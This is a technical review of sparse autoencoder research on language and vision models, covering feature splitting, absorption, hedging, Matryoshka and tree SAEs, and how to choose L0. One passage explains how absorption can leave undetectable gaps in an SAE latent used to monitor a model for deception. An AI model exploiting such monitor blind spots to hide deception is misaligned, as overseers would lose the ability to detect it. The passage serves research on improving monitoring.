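The test needs a labelled concept, so it cannot find splits that nobody has thought of. It is also run on one dictionary at a time, so it does not show that a single "letter L" latent existed in a narrower one. A second latent can also raise F1 for other reasons, such as correcting the first one's false positives, which is why Chanin and colleagues also read the examples. They did not regard the L split as a problem, because both latents were easy to find and a user might want either one latent or two.

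### Finer features or arbitrary combinations?

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of features. In their account, the language model represents similar features in nearly the same direction, and a narrow dictionary covers each cluster with one less specific latent. If so, splitting reveals finer levels of a real structure that a narrow dictionary usefully summarizes. This would explain some odd latents in the 512-latent dictionary that fired on every instance of one token, such as a "P" at the start of a word. Wider dictionaries replaced these with many "P" latents for different contexts.

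Another explanation is that a wide dictionary may contain combinations, such as a single latent for "blue square", because one active latent is sparser than separate latents for "blue" and "square". If so, a more specific latent is no closer to the model's own units than a broader one, and no dictionary width is uniquely correct. Bricken and colleagues had already noticed that latents merged as well as split as the dictionary got wider, so the refinement did not form a tidy tree.

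Leask and colleagues base their case against canonical units on two tests. The first checks whether narrow dictionaries miss information that wider ones contain, and the second checks whether the latents of wide dictionaries can be decomposed.

### Stitching dictionaries together

SAE stitching tests whether a narrow SAE is complete by adding latents from a wider SAE and measuring the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the added latent represents information that the narrow SAE lacked, and it is called a novel latent. If the error rises, the narrow SAE already represented that information and now adds it twice. This kind of latent is called a reconstruction latent, and it can replace its counterparts in the narrow SAE instead of being added alongside them.

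Testing every combination would take too much computation, so they classified each latent in the wider SAE by its highest cosine similarity to any decoder direction in the narrow SAE. For GPT-2 small, a latent below 0.7 counted as novel. For Gemma 2 2B, a threshold of 0.4 best separated helpful from harmful additions.

In one experiment, eight SAEs were trained on GPT-2 small, with widths from 768 to 98,304 latents. Of the latents in the 1,536-latent SAE, 657 were novel relative to the 768-latent SAE. Adding all 657 to the 768-latent SAE cut its squared error by almost 10 percent, which closed about half of the gap in error between the two SAEs. One of these latents fired on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the 768-latent SAE had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. When this latent was active, the 768-latent SAE's error was 0.59 higher than on other inputs, compared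 with 0.29 higher for the 1,536-latent SAE.

Random differences between training runs probably do not explain why there are so many novel latents. When Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of equal width, 94 percent of latents had a counterpart above the 0.7 threshold, against 57 percent here. By adding the novel latents and then swapping groups of reconstruction latents, they could move step by step from the SAE with 768 latents to the one with 12,288. The swaps almost always lowered L0, which is expected if the wider SAE describes the same information with fewer active latents.

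Narrow dictionaries therefore leave features out, and widening them adds some of the missing features as well as splitting existing latents. This is consistent with both readings, because Bricken and colleagues would also expect a small dictionary to be incomplete, and stitching cannot show whether a large enough one would be complete.

### Taking latents apart

Leask and colleagues tested whether latents in wide dictionaries are indivisible by training a meta-SAE, an SAE whose training data are the decoder directions of another SAE. It reconstructed each of the 49,152 directions in a GPT-2 dictionary from a second dictionary of 2,304 meta-latents, with about four active per direction. A latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The meta-latents for a rugby latent included sport,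 Ireland and words starting with "R".

Leask and colleagues checked whether such decompositions make sense by giving GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asking it to pick the right latent out of five. It was right for 73 percent of 1,000 latents, compared with 20 percent expected from guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar width. Replacing each meta-latent's direction with its closest match in that SAE, and retraining the encoder, made the reconstruction only slightly worse. They conclude that many latents in wide dictionaries are combinations of latents from narrower ones.

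The evidence for this is weaker than the Einstein example suggests. The meta-SAE explained 55 percent of the variance in the decoder directions, and the rest may include whatever is specific to Einstein. The four wrong answers in the quiz were random latents, so a rough idea of the topic would often have been enough to pick the right one. Shared components also fit Bricken and colleagues' conjecture that similar features have similar directions because they have similar effects on the model's output. The experiment also does not show whether GPT-2 uses "Einstein" as a unit, for instance to recall facts about him that do not follow from his being a famous German scientist.

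*MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) trains a small meta-SAE alongside the main SAE and penalizes the main SAE when the meta-SAE can easily reconstruct its decoder directions. On GPT-2 large, this reduced a measure of how much latents fire together by 7.5 percent and raised an automated interpretability score by 7.6 percent. The SAE also degraded the language model's loss more, by 3.1 percent instead of 2.5 percent. Some of the blending therefore comes from the usual training objective, although the change was modest.

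Leask and colleagues used single latents as probes on eight datasets and found that the effect of width on accuracy varied between datasets, which fits their advice to choose the width to suit the task. They studied only two language models and no dictionaries as large as those for Claude 3 Sonnet, so splitting could still stop at some greater width.

### Does splitting ever stop?

In Dorrell's analysis, latents keep splitting as the dictionary gets wider until the L1 penalty stops them. If an input activates two latents and the dictionary has an unused one, a latent pointing directly at that input can reconstruct it equally well with a lower L1 penalty. With unlimited width, this leads to one latent for every distinct direction in the data, and features that trace out curves would supply infinitely many directions. But once the length of the error on every input is below a threshold set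 by the penalty's weight, adding another latent can't reduce the loss.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, looked for such a stopping point in networks with a known task. They trained networks with 64 hidden neurons to solve three parity problems, each of which was to determine whether four bits contained an odd or even number of ones. They trained SAEs on these networks with widths from half to 16 times the number of neurons, and with L1 weights from 0.01 to 10.

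Instead of counting latents, they computed an effective number of features,

$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i ,$$

where $p_i$ is latent $i$'s share of all activation in the dictionary. Four latents with equal shares give $F = 4$. If one has 97 percent and the other three have 1 percent each, $F$ is only about 1.2. When a latent splits into several that share its activation, $F$ rises.

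With an L1 weight of 0.1 or more, $F$ levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a weight of 0.01, it kept growing at every width they tested. They attribute this growth to the SAE splitting single features into spurious pieces. At a weight of 10, the penalty suppressed the features altogether.

This shows that the feature count need not keep growing, at least in a small network whose task limits how many meaningful features there can be. Language has a long tail of rare concepts and no such limit. A plateau in $F$ also does not show that the latents are correct, since extra latents that hardly ever fire add almost nothing to $F$. Bereska and colleagues recommend comparing counts only between networks analysed with identical settings.

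A strong penalty stopped the growth here, but the sparser Gemma Scope SAEs split more. These findings may be compatible, because the probing test counts how many latents share one labelled concept, whereas $F$ measures how widely activation is spread over the whole dictionary. A strong penalty could both split a concept into separate latents and outweigh the benefit of using latents to reduce small remaining errors.

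*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) makes the best recent case for real units. It proves that if activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, and the SAE may use the right number of latents per input, wider dictionaries recover more of those directions, starting with the most common. The paper tests this on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector, using TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70 percent of the directions in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in every wider dictionary.

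Their theory also predicts that a general latent lost to splitting should return once the dictionary is wide enough. For words starting with "a", it did. The table shows the share of words with each two-letter beginning on which the best "starts with a" latent fired:

| Width | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

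At the middle width, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" each included part of the general "a" direction. The widest SAE had both a general latent and specific ones. It could also use 128 active latents per input, compared with 32 for the two narrower SAEs. When Peng and colleagues raised this limit in the narrower SAEs, the dip disappeared, so they suspect that overly tight sparsity is the main cause of splitting. Dorrell's result does not contradict this, because an L1 penalty penalizes every extra activation, whereas TopK lets an SAE use all $k$ latents without a penalty.

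The table also shows why matching latents by direction can overstate their stability. The "a" latent in the 2,048-latent dictionary points almost exactly along the general direction but misses most "ab" words. When Peng and colleagues instead matched latents by how they fire, 60 percent persisted in one model and 66 percent in the other.

Leask and colleagues write latents from wide dictionaries as combinations of latents from narrower ones. Peng and colleagues do the reverse, treating the widest dictionary's latents as stand-ins for the true units. For example, they write a "transform" latent at width 4,096 as a mixture of latents for the word itself, electrical transformers and the Transformers film franchise. Either decomposition can be made to look sensible, so looking sensible is not evidence for which latents are basic.

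The geometry of related latents is a better test. Bricken and colleagues expected true features to form tight clusters, while Peng and colleagues expect the clusters to disappear once each unit has its own latent. Among Peng and colleagues' latents for words starting with "a", the median cosine similarity fell from 0.144 at a width of about 32,000 to 0.008 at 131,072, although the number of active latents also doubled. They have not yet run these tests on the residual stream of a language model, where Leask and colleagues found their combinations.

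## Why does a general latent fail to fire on some of its own examples?

The pressure towards sparsity can split a concept into latents that are still easy to find, such as the separate ones for lowercase and capital L. It can also make a general latent miss some of its own examples. In one Gemma Scope SAE for the third layer of Gemma-2-2B, latent 6510 fires on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short", where latent 1085 fires instead. Latent 1085 responds only to variants of the word "short". In feature absorption, as Chanin and colleagues named this fault, a latent for a general concept doesn't fire on cases where a more specific latent has taken over its direction.

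Latent 6510 detects words starting with S with an F1 of 0.81. Gemma can spell "short", and a linear probe on the same activations classifies the word correctly, so the activations do contain the first-letter information.

Chanin and colleagues traced it to latent 1085. This latent's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. They set each active latent to zero in turn and measured how far the model's score for the letter S fell relative to its average score for the other letters. Zeroing latent 1085 had by far the largest effect. When they removed the "starts with S" component from its direction and repeated the test, the effect disappeared.

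### Why a gap lowers the loss

Let $p$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $c$ the direction for "short". They are perpendicular unit vectors, and $c$ never occurs without $p$. The activation is $p$ for most S words and $p + c$ for "short".

An honest dictionary has one latent along $p$ and one along $c$. On "short", both fire with strength 1, which gives an L1 cost of 2. The absorbed dictionary keeps the latent along $p$ but replaces the other with one along $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$. On "short", this second latent fires alone with strength $\sqrt{2}$, and

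$$\sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{p + c}{\sqrt{2}} = p + c,$$

so the reconstruction is still perfect and the cost falls to $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The two dictionaries treat all other S words identically. Any L1 penalty, however small, therefore favours the absorbed one.

The general latent fails to fire on some of its examples because its encoder row changes from $p$ to $p - c$, which has a dot product of 1 with $p$ and 0 with $p + c$. Its decoder direction is still exactly $p$, so a researcher who looked only at decoder directions would see a perfect "starts with S" latent.

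Training can reach this solution gradually. Chanin and colleagues consider a family of codes in which the general latent's encoder row is $p - \delta c$ and the specific latent's decoder direction is proportional to $c + \delta p$, with $\delta$ running from 0 to 1. Every code in the family reconstructs perfectly. If decoder directions have length 1, the L1 penalty on "short" is $(1 - \delta) + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$, which falls steadily from 2 to 1.41 as $\delta$ rises. Their proof doesn't fix the decoder lengths, so there the penalty falls from 2 to 1.

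They also trained SAEs with four latents on data made from four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature could occur only alongside another, the latents for those two showed the absorbed pattern, while the other two stayed correct. A BatchTopK SAE, which has no L1 penalty, showed the same pattern on a slightly larger problem. In that SAE, when the general latent stays silent, another latent can fire in its place, which improves the reconstruction.

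### Partial absorption and tied weights

In the example above, $p$ always has strength 1. When Chanin and colleagues let its strength vary, the general latent sometimes fired weakly instead of falling silent, which they call partial absorption:

| Strength of $p$ | Strength of $c$ | General latent | Specific latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
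| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

The specific latent can add $p$ and $c$ only in a fixed ratio, here about 0.78 of $p$ for each unit of $c$. The general latent supplies the missing $p$, which is 0.22 in the second row and 0.12 in the third. In the last row, $p$ is weaker than 0.78, so the general latent has nothing left to add.

Absorption can happen even when $c$ sometimes occurs without $p$. In another run, 5 percent of the occurrences of $c$ came without $p$, and the general latent still fired at only 0.67 when both were present. In toy runs with a heavier L1 penalty, it did not fire at all on those inputs.

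Absorption requires an encoder that differs from the decoder. If training forces the two to share weights, a latent with decoder direction $p$ also has encoder direction $p$. Its dot product with the input is then 1 for both $p$ and $p + c$, so it cannot fire on $p$ and stay silent on $p + c$. Tying the weights removed absorption in toy models, including one with ten features in nine dimensions, although the reconstruction there was no longer perfect. These experiments did not include a language model.

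### Measuring absorption in language models

Chanin and colleagues measured absorption on the same first-letter task that they used for splitting. Each prompt gave Gemma-2-2B a few solved examples and then a new word, and they read the activations at that word. They computed an absorption rate for each letter as follows:

1. Use k-sparse probing to find all the latents that share the concept, so that an ordinary split does not count as absorption.
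2. Collect the tokens that a linear probe classifies correctly but on which all of these latents are silent.
3. On each of these tokens, or on a sample of 200, estimate how much each active latent affects the model's answer.
4. Count the token as absorbed if the most influential latent has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0.
5. Divide the number of absorbed tokens by the number that the probe classifies correctly.

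"A is for Absorption" found absorption in every SAE it tested. These included hundreds of Gemma Scope SAEs, which use JumpReLU, L1-trained SAEs for two other small models, and TopK SAEs for one of those two. The absorption rate was higher in wider dictionaries and in sparser ones. It varied widely from letter to letter and showed no obvious pattern across layers.

Making the code less sparse only partly helps. In SAEs with a low L0, the first-letter latents were usually right when they fired but missed many cases. Those in SAEs with a high L0 missed fewer cases but produced more false positives. No Gemma Scope SAE matched the linear probe's average F1.

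The metric probably undercounts absorption, because it leaves out general latents that fire weakly and cases where several latents absorb the direction together. It also stops working after layer 17, because by then Gemma has copied the letter to the position where it will answer, so changing the activations at the word has little effect. But absorption may be more common for spelling than for concepts where the specific case doesn't always imply the general one. A word always has the same first letter, so a latent for one word can take over the letter's direction without ever representing the wrong letter.

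### A detector with unpredictable gaps

Suppose a safety team monitors a model using a latent that seems to represent deception. If a particular kind of deception has its own latent, the general latent may never fire on it. The team can't find this gap by reading the texts on which the general latent fires, because the missed cases are not among them. Chanin and colleagues could find such gaps for spelling because they had labels for every token, but nobody has a complete set of labelled examples of deception.

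The activations still contain the missing information, and a linear probe can often recover it. But training a probe requires labelled examples, and much of the appeal of an SAE is that it can find concepts nobody has labelled.

Interventions on individual latents can also have uneven effects. Chanin and colleagues tried to change Gemma's answer about a token's first letter by switching off the latent for the true letter and switching on the latent for another. With the best SAEs the edit often worked, but the averages hid large differences between tokens, with the answer changing completely for some and not at all for others.

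### A threshold for a different kind of absorption

In the example with $p$ and $c$, any L1 penalty is enough to favour absorption. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) derives a threshold above which the penalty favours a different outcome, in which one latent for a whole family, such as "fruit", replaces separate latents for "apple", "banana" and "pear". That replacement loses detail, whereas in the absorption Chanin and colleagues describe, the specific latent takes over part of the general one and the reconstruction loses nothing.

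In their model, each child feature has the direction $v + \alpha r_i$. All the children share the parent direction $v$, each has its own perpendicular direction $r_i$, and $\alpha$ sets how much they differ. Suppose $k$ children are present and every active latent costs $\lambda$. Using one latent per child costs $\lambda k$ and leaves no error. Using the parent latent alone costs $\lambda$ and leaves a squared error of $\alpha^2 k$. The parent alone is cheaper when $\lambda$ exceeds

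$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.5 for two active children and about 0.31 for five.

The formula matched simulated data within 15 percent in all 30 settings, but that test compared the losses of the two codes directly, so it mostly confirms the algebra. When Zhang and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on such data, the SAEs switched codes within one step of the predicted sparsity in 12 of 16 settings.

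The evidence from a language model is weaker. Zhang and colleagues tested public SAEs for Pythia-160m on 50 families of words from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. They preregistered a prediction that the threshold would correlate with a measure of absorption at −0.6 or below, but the correlation was +0.41. They traced this partly to the effect of family size and developed a new measure, based on how closely decoder directions match the parent compared with the children. On families they had not used before, the new measure gave correlations of −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11, which did not appear with randomly assembled families.

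The test uses family size in place of $k$, and these correlations hold family size fixed, so the predicted threshold varies only with how much the children differ. The result therefore supports the claim that dictionaries favour the parent direction more when its children are alike, but it does not show a sharp boundary in a real SAE. Zhang and colleagues also state that their theorem does not predict gaps like the one at "short".

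### Matryoshka SAEs

The best-studied remedy changes the training objective for the general latents. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) train one dictionary so that its first few latents must reconstruct the input without the rest, in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. Two groups developed the idea independently and gave it the same name, according to *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs*.

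Their main SAE has 65,536 latents and five nested levels, which contain the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. The encoder computes the activations once, with the BatchTopK rule. The decoder then builds a reconstruction from the first 2,048 latents, adds the contribution of the next group to get the second reconstruction, and so on. Training minimises the sum of the five squared errors,

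$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \Big\lVert x - b_{\text{dec}} - \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i \Big\rVert^2,$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the list of five sizes, plus an extra term that keeps latents from dying.

To see why this discourages absorption, suppose the "starts with S" latent is in the first group and the "short" latent is in a later one. On the word "short", the first level can reconstruct $p$ but not $c$, which leaves a squared error of 1. If the general latent doesn't fire, the first level reconstructs neither and its error rises to 2. The absorbing latent can't reduce this error because the first level doesn't include it. The same increase occurs at every level that contains the general latent but not the specific one. If both latents are in the same group, there is no such increase, and absorption still lowers the training loss.

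Bussmann and colleagues trained these SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and compared them with ordinary BatchTopK SAEs. At an L0 of 40, the results were:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The rise in the language model's loss was also about the same at higher values of L0. Training took about 50 percent longer. The latents also shared less with one another, as measured by a meta-SAE, which explained 42 percent of the variance in the decoder directions of a Matryoshka SAE, compared with 55 percent for BatchTopK.

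With three levels, the SAE preserved the language model's predictions better but absorbed more. With ten, it absorbed slightly less, but it preserved predictions significantly worse and scored significantly lower on automated interpretability. Giving the smaller levels less weight in the loss also helped preserve predictions but increased absorption.

Bussmann and colleagues conclude that absorption comes from a short-sighted training objective and is not a fundamental limit on SAEs. The fall from 0.49 to 0.05 is strong evidence for this on first letters. But they found no clear advantage on models trained to play chess and Othello, where the relevant board features are known. The narrow inner levels also have too few latents for all the features, which encourages hedging. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting does not guarantee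 that the same useful latents appear at another sparsity level or in another training run.

### Other remedies

A Matryoshka SAE raises the loss when a general latent fails to fire, but it does not record which latents are special cases of which. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds this relation into the network by assigning specific latents to parents and setting a child's activation to zero whenever its parent is inactive. A "short" latent with "starts with S" as its parent could then fire only when its parent does. The architecture has to enforce this because, as Chanin and colleagues proved, firing both latents gives a higher loss under an L1 penalty than absorption does. Training also uses nested reconstructions and periodically moves dead children to parents that need more of them.

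On GPT-2 small, Tree SAEs had about as little absorption as Matryoshka SAEs and reconstructed the activations better. Their main drawback was that they had many dead latents. Cao and colleagues also found that two latents can fire together without being parent and child. One latent fired mainly on words about time, such as "today" and "morning", but it also fired weakly whenever a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" did. The political latent would have counted as its child in a test based only on firing.

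They also tested SAEs based on matching pursuit, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next. These SAEs had the best reconstruction but showed more absorption than ordinary TopK SAEs. The example with $p$ and $c$ suggests why. If the dictionary contains a latent along $p + c$, the method picks it first on the word "short", which leaves nothing for the latent along $p$ to reconstruct. This can happen even when the encoder and decoder share weights, so the toy result about tied weights may not extend to encoders that work in steps.

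*C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues) adds a penalty to the loss when latents with similar directions are active across a batch of inputs. In the example, the absorbing latent has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the general latent, while a latent for $c$ alone has a similarity of 0. The penalty compares latents across inputs because the general and absorbing latents rarely fire on the same input. On Gemma-2-2B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B, it reduced both splitting and absorption without worsening reconstruction. It is easier to adopt than a new architecture because it can be added to existing SAE designs.

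### Learned hierarchies in image models

Even if the general latent always fires, its strength can be misleading. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) compared six types of SAE on activations from three vision models. For most of the SAE types, they built a hierarchy after training by linking two latents as parent and child if the parent was active for at least 90 percent of the child's activity, weighted by activation strength.

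Many of the hierarchies made sense. One had a latent for birds above one for chickens, which was above latents for roosters, hens and eggs. Another grouped swimming pools with billiards tables, probably because the image model was trained on captions that use the word "pool" for both. Even ordinary TopK SAEs produced sensible groups, which covered about a third of their latents.

Grandien and colleagues distinguish hard absorption, where the parent latent does not fire, from a soft form, where both latents fire but the parent gets weaker as the child gets stronger. To detect the soft form, they measured the correlation between each parent's activation and that of its strongest child. The average correlation was positive for every kind of SAE, but each kind had many groups where it was negative. Matryoshka training reduced hard absorption but did not remove the soft form.

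Building the hierarchy into the network did not solve the problem either. In one such design, each of 361 parents had 16 children that fired consistently with it. But many of the children had no clear meaning, and the strengths of parents and children were still poorly correlated.

Weak activation in a general (parent) latent is not always a mistake, because an image can show an egg clearly without showing that it came from a chicken. Grandien and colleagues therefore expect the activations of parents and children to rise together only on average. But a monitor that raises an alarm when a general latent passes a fixed threshold could still miss the clearest examples of a special case, because soft absorption weakens the general latent most on those inputs.

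## When does one latent mix several features?

The narrow inner levels of a Matryoshka SAE are prone to what Chanin and colleagues call feature hedging, in which a latent takes in parts of correlated features that have no latent of their own. A latent can also mix features because the SAE lets too few or too many latents fire at once. A composite latent represents a whole combination of features, such as "red triangle". These faults can look alike, but a wider dictionary fixes some and worsens others.

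### Too few latents

Hedging already appears with one latent and two features. Suppose the features have perpendicular directions, and their strengths have variances of 0.2 and 0.1 and a covariance of 0.05, so they tend to be strong together. To keep the calculation simple, subtract the average activation and let the latent take negative values, with no sparsity penalty. The SAE then projects each activation onto a single direction. The direction with the smallest squared error is the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix

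$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.05 \\ 0.05 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its angle $\theta$ from the first feature satisfies

$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2 \times 0.05}{0.2 - 0.1} = 1,$$

so the best latent tilts 22.5 degrees towards the second feature. It leaves an average error of 0.079, while a latent pointing exactly along the first feature leaves 0.1. With a covariance of −0.05, the latent tilts just as far the other way and contains a negative amount of the second feature. With no covariance, it doesn't tilt at all.

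Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained SAEs with a single latent. Feature 1 was present on 25 percent of inputs, and they varied how often feature 2 accompanied it:

| Relation | Feature 2 present when feature 1 is | Feature 2 present when feature 1 is not | What the latent learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | Feature 1 only |
| Hierarchical | 20% | 0% | Feature 1 plus some of feature 2 |
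| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | The same, unless the L1 penalty was high |
| Negatively correlated | 10% | 20% | Feature 1 minus some of feature 2 |

In the hierarchical case, the latent contained about a quarter as much of feature 2 as of feature 1. The eigenvector calculation predicts a ratio of 0.24. It uses average squares and products instead of variances because the activation is zero whenever feature 1 is absent.

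A heavier L1 penalty reduces mixing only when the features are positively correlated, because a latent whose encoder includes some of feature 2 then also fires when feature 2 occurs alone, which adds to the penalty. It doesn't help in a hierarchy, where feature 2 never occurs alone, or with negative correlation, where the mixture doesn't make the latent fire more often. Even in the independent case, the SAE's constant vector $b_{\text{dec}}$ pointed along feature 2 with a length of 0.2, that feature's average strength.

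Reconstruction error causes hedging, whereas the pressure for sparsity causes absorption. Hedging occurs when one of the correlated features has no latent. Absorption occurs when both features have latents, and it requires the features to form a hierarchy, not just to be correlated. Absorption leaves the general latent's decoder direction correct, while hedging changes the encoder and decoder in the same way.

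For that reason, tying the encoder to the decoder does not prevent hedging, although it removed absorption in toy models. *Broken Latents*, a blog post from December 2024, describes tied SAEs with five latents trained on 20 features. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered the five whose omission would have increased the error most. When a feature without a latent was made to accompany two of those five, both latents took in part of the extra feature and a negative part of each other. The negative parts probably keep the SAE from counting the extra feature twice when both latents fire.

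### Measuring hedging in language models

Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging in language models by adding latents to trained SAEs. If an old latent contains part of a feature that has no latent of its own, giving that feature one should remove that part from the old latent.

They trained each SAE on 250 million tokens, added 64 latents and trained it on another 250 million. They also trained a copy without the new latents on the same text. For each old latent, they took the difference between its decoder directions in the two SAEs and measured how much of it lay in the space spanned by the new latents. They subtracted the same measurement for 64 random directions, and called the average over the old latents the hedging degree. They used decoder directions so that absorption would not count.

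In SAEs of 128 to 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2B, the hedging degree fell as width increased but never reached zero. It was much higher at widths of 4,096 and below, and width affected it much more than L0 did.

A single latent added to a separate SAE with 8,192 latents came to fire on CSS files (style sheets) linked from web pages. The existing latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link such files. Before the addition, the "rel" latent had apparently also represented part of the feature for linked CSS files.

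The hedging degree's fall with width supports the toy model, but the measure may also count changes other than hedging. Random directions are a weak baseline because trained latents point in the directions where activations vary most, and the old latents probably change most in those directions too. The measure would also count ordinary splitting. For example, if one latent points midway between base64 letters and base64 digits, adding a latent for digits lets the old one move towards letters.

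### Balancing hedging against absorption

Matryoshka SAEs trade absorption for hedging, and the two faults push a general latent's encoder in opposite directions. Hedging adds a positive amount of the special case, and absorption adds a negative amount. Chanin and colleagues therefore gave each level its own weight $\beta_m$ in the loss,

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \beta_m \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2,$$

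where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents. Setting every weight to 1 gives an ordinary Matryoshka SAE, and setting all but the last to 0 gives an ordinary SAE.

They tested this balanced Matryoshka SAE on one parent feature with three equally common children. The inner level held only the parent's latent. The SAE showed absorption with an inner weight of 0. When the inner level alone trained the parent's latent, the SAE showed hedging instead. At a weight of 0.25, these two errors nearly cancelled, and the SAE was almost perfect.

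The balance was less exact when the children accompanied the parent 2, 20 and 50 percent of the time. The best weight was then about 0.17, which left slight hedging for the most common child and slight absorption for the rarest. A single weight can't suit every child, so Chanin and colleagues suggest learning a separate weight for each latent.

Chanin and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with five levels, from 128 to 32,768 latents. The best overall setting gave each level about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one, so the smallest level counted about a third as much as the full dictionary. This setting kept absorption low and did better than both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs on sparse probing, on splitting, and on a test of whether removing one class's latents leaves the other classes detectable. But on a closely related test, which removes an unwanted concept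 from a classifier, SAEs with more weight on the inner levels did better, and Chanin and colleagues could not explain why the two tests disagreed.

### Too few active latents

Even when a dictionary has a latent for every feature, one latent can mix several features if too few latents may fire at once. In synthetic data, researchers can count the features present in an average input. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, call this number the true L0 and show what happens when the SAE's L0 differs from it.

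Their smallest experiment had five perpendicular features, each present on 40 percent of inputs, for a true L0 of 2. The first feature was positively correlated with the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with five latents and an L0 of 2 recovered all five features exactly. They then initialized another SAE with the correct dictionary and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The latents for the other four features each came to include some of the first feature, or a negative amount of it when the correlation was negative.

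Most pairs of topics rarely occur together, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect negative mixing to be common in language models. A latent for French poetry might contain a negative amount of "Harry Potter", which has no sensible interpretation.

A small example from their proof shows why the true dictionary loses. Two perpendicular features each have strength 1 when present. Feature 1 occurs alone on 40 percent of inputs, both occur on another 40 percent, and neither occurs on the rest. Only one latent may fire. The true dictionary omits feature 2 whenever both are present, so its average squared error is 0.4. Now suppose the first latent points along $0.6 f_1 + 0.4 f_2$. Its error is 0.308 when feature 1 is alone and 0.077 when both are present, and the average is

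$$0.4 \times 0.308 + 0.4 \times 0.077 \approx 0.154.$$

Another wrong dictionary, with one latent for feature 1 and one for the combination of the two features, does even better because it reconstructs every input perfectly with a single active latent. An L0 that is too low can therefore produce composite latents as well as blurred ones.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove a more general result for TopK SAEs with tied weights and perpendicular features. If some inputs contain more than $k$ features, the true dictionary is not even a local minimum of the reconstruction error, so training moves away from it. In the proof, mixing is always positive. In their experiments, though, uncorrelated features did not mix, and negatively correlated ones mixed negatively. This is probably because the proof leaves out the SAE's biases, which are constant vectors that can supply the average amount of a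 missing feature.

In a larger test with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an SAE trained with an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, while the true dictionary, restricted to the same L0, had an error of 4.88. The correct dictionary would therefore look worse than the trained one on a plot of reconstruction against sparsity. This is a stronger objection to the sparsity–fidelity frontier than the encoder's effect on it.

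### Too many active latents

Setting L0 too high also produces mixed latents. On the same data, some latents combined several features at an L0 of 18, though many were still correct, whereas an L0 of 5 damaged every latent. A high L0 probably causes mixing because it lets more latents fire than there are features present. Many different dictionaries can then reconstruct the input well, and sparsity no longer singles out the true one. This may also explain why recovery collapsed in Lamsiyah and colleagues' synthetic example when $k$ rose from 20 to 50.

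An SAE also recovers more easily from an L0 that is too high than from one that is too low. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso lowered L0 from 20 to the correct 11 during training, the SAE learned the right features. When they raised it from 2 to 11, many latents stayed wrong. The blog post *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* describes another remedy, which is to train one SAE on a low-L0 loss and a high-L0 loss together. With the right balance between the two losses, the SAE recovered the true features in a toy model.

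### Choosing L0

The true L0 of a language model is unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a diagnostic based on the decoder. If many latents contain a little of the same feature, their directions become more alike. Two latents that each have a component of 0.3 along a shared feature, and are otherwise perpendicular, have a cosine similarity of 0.09 instead of 0. The diagnostic averages the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of latents:

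$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{m(m-1)} \sum_{i<j} \lvert \cos(d_i, d_j) \rvert .$$

Researchers train SAEs at several values of L0 and look for the value that gives the lowest $c_{\text{dec}}$. In the 50-feature toy model, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0.

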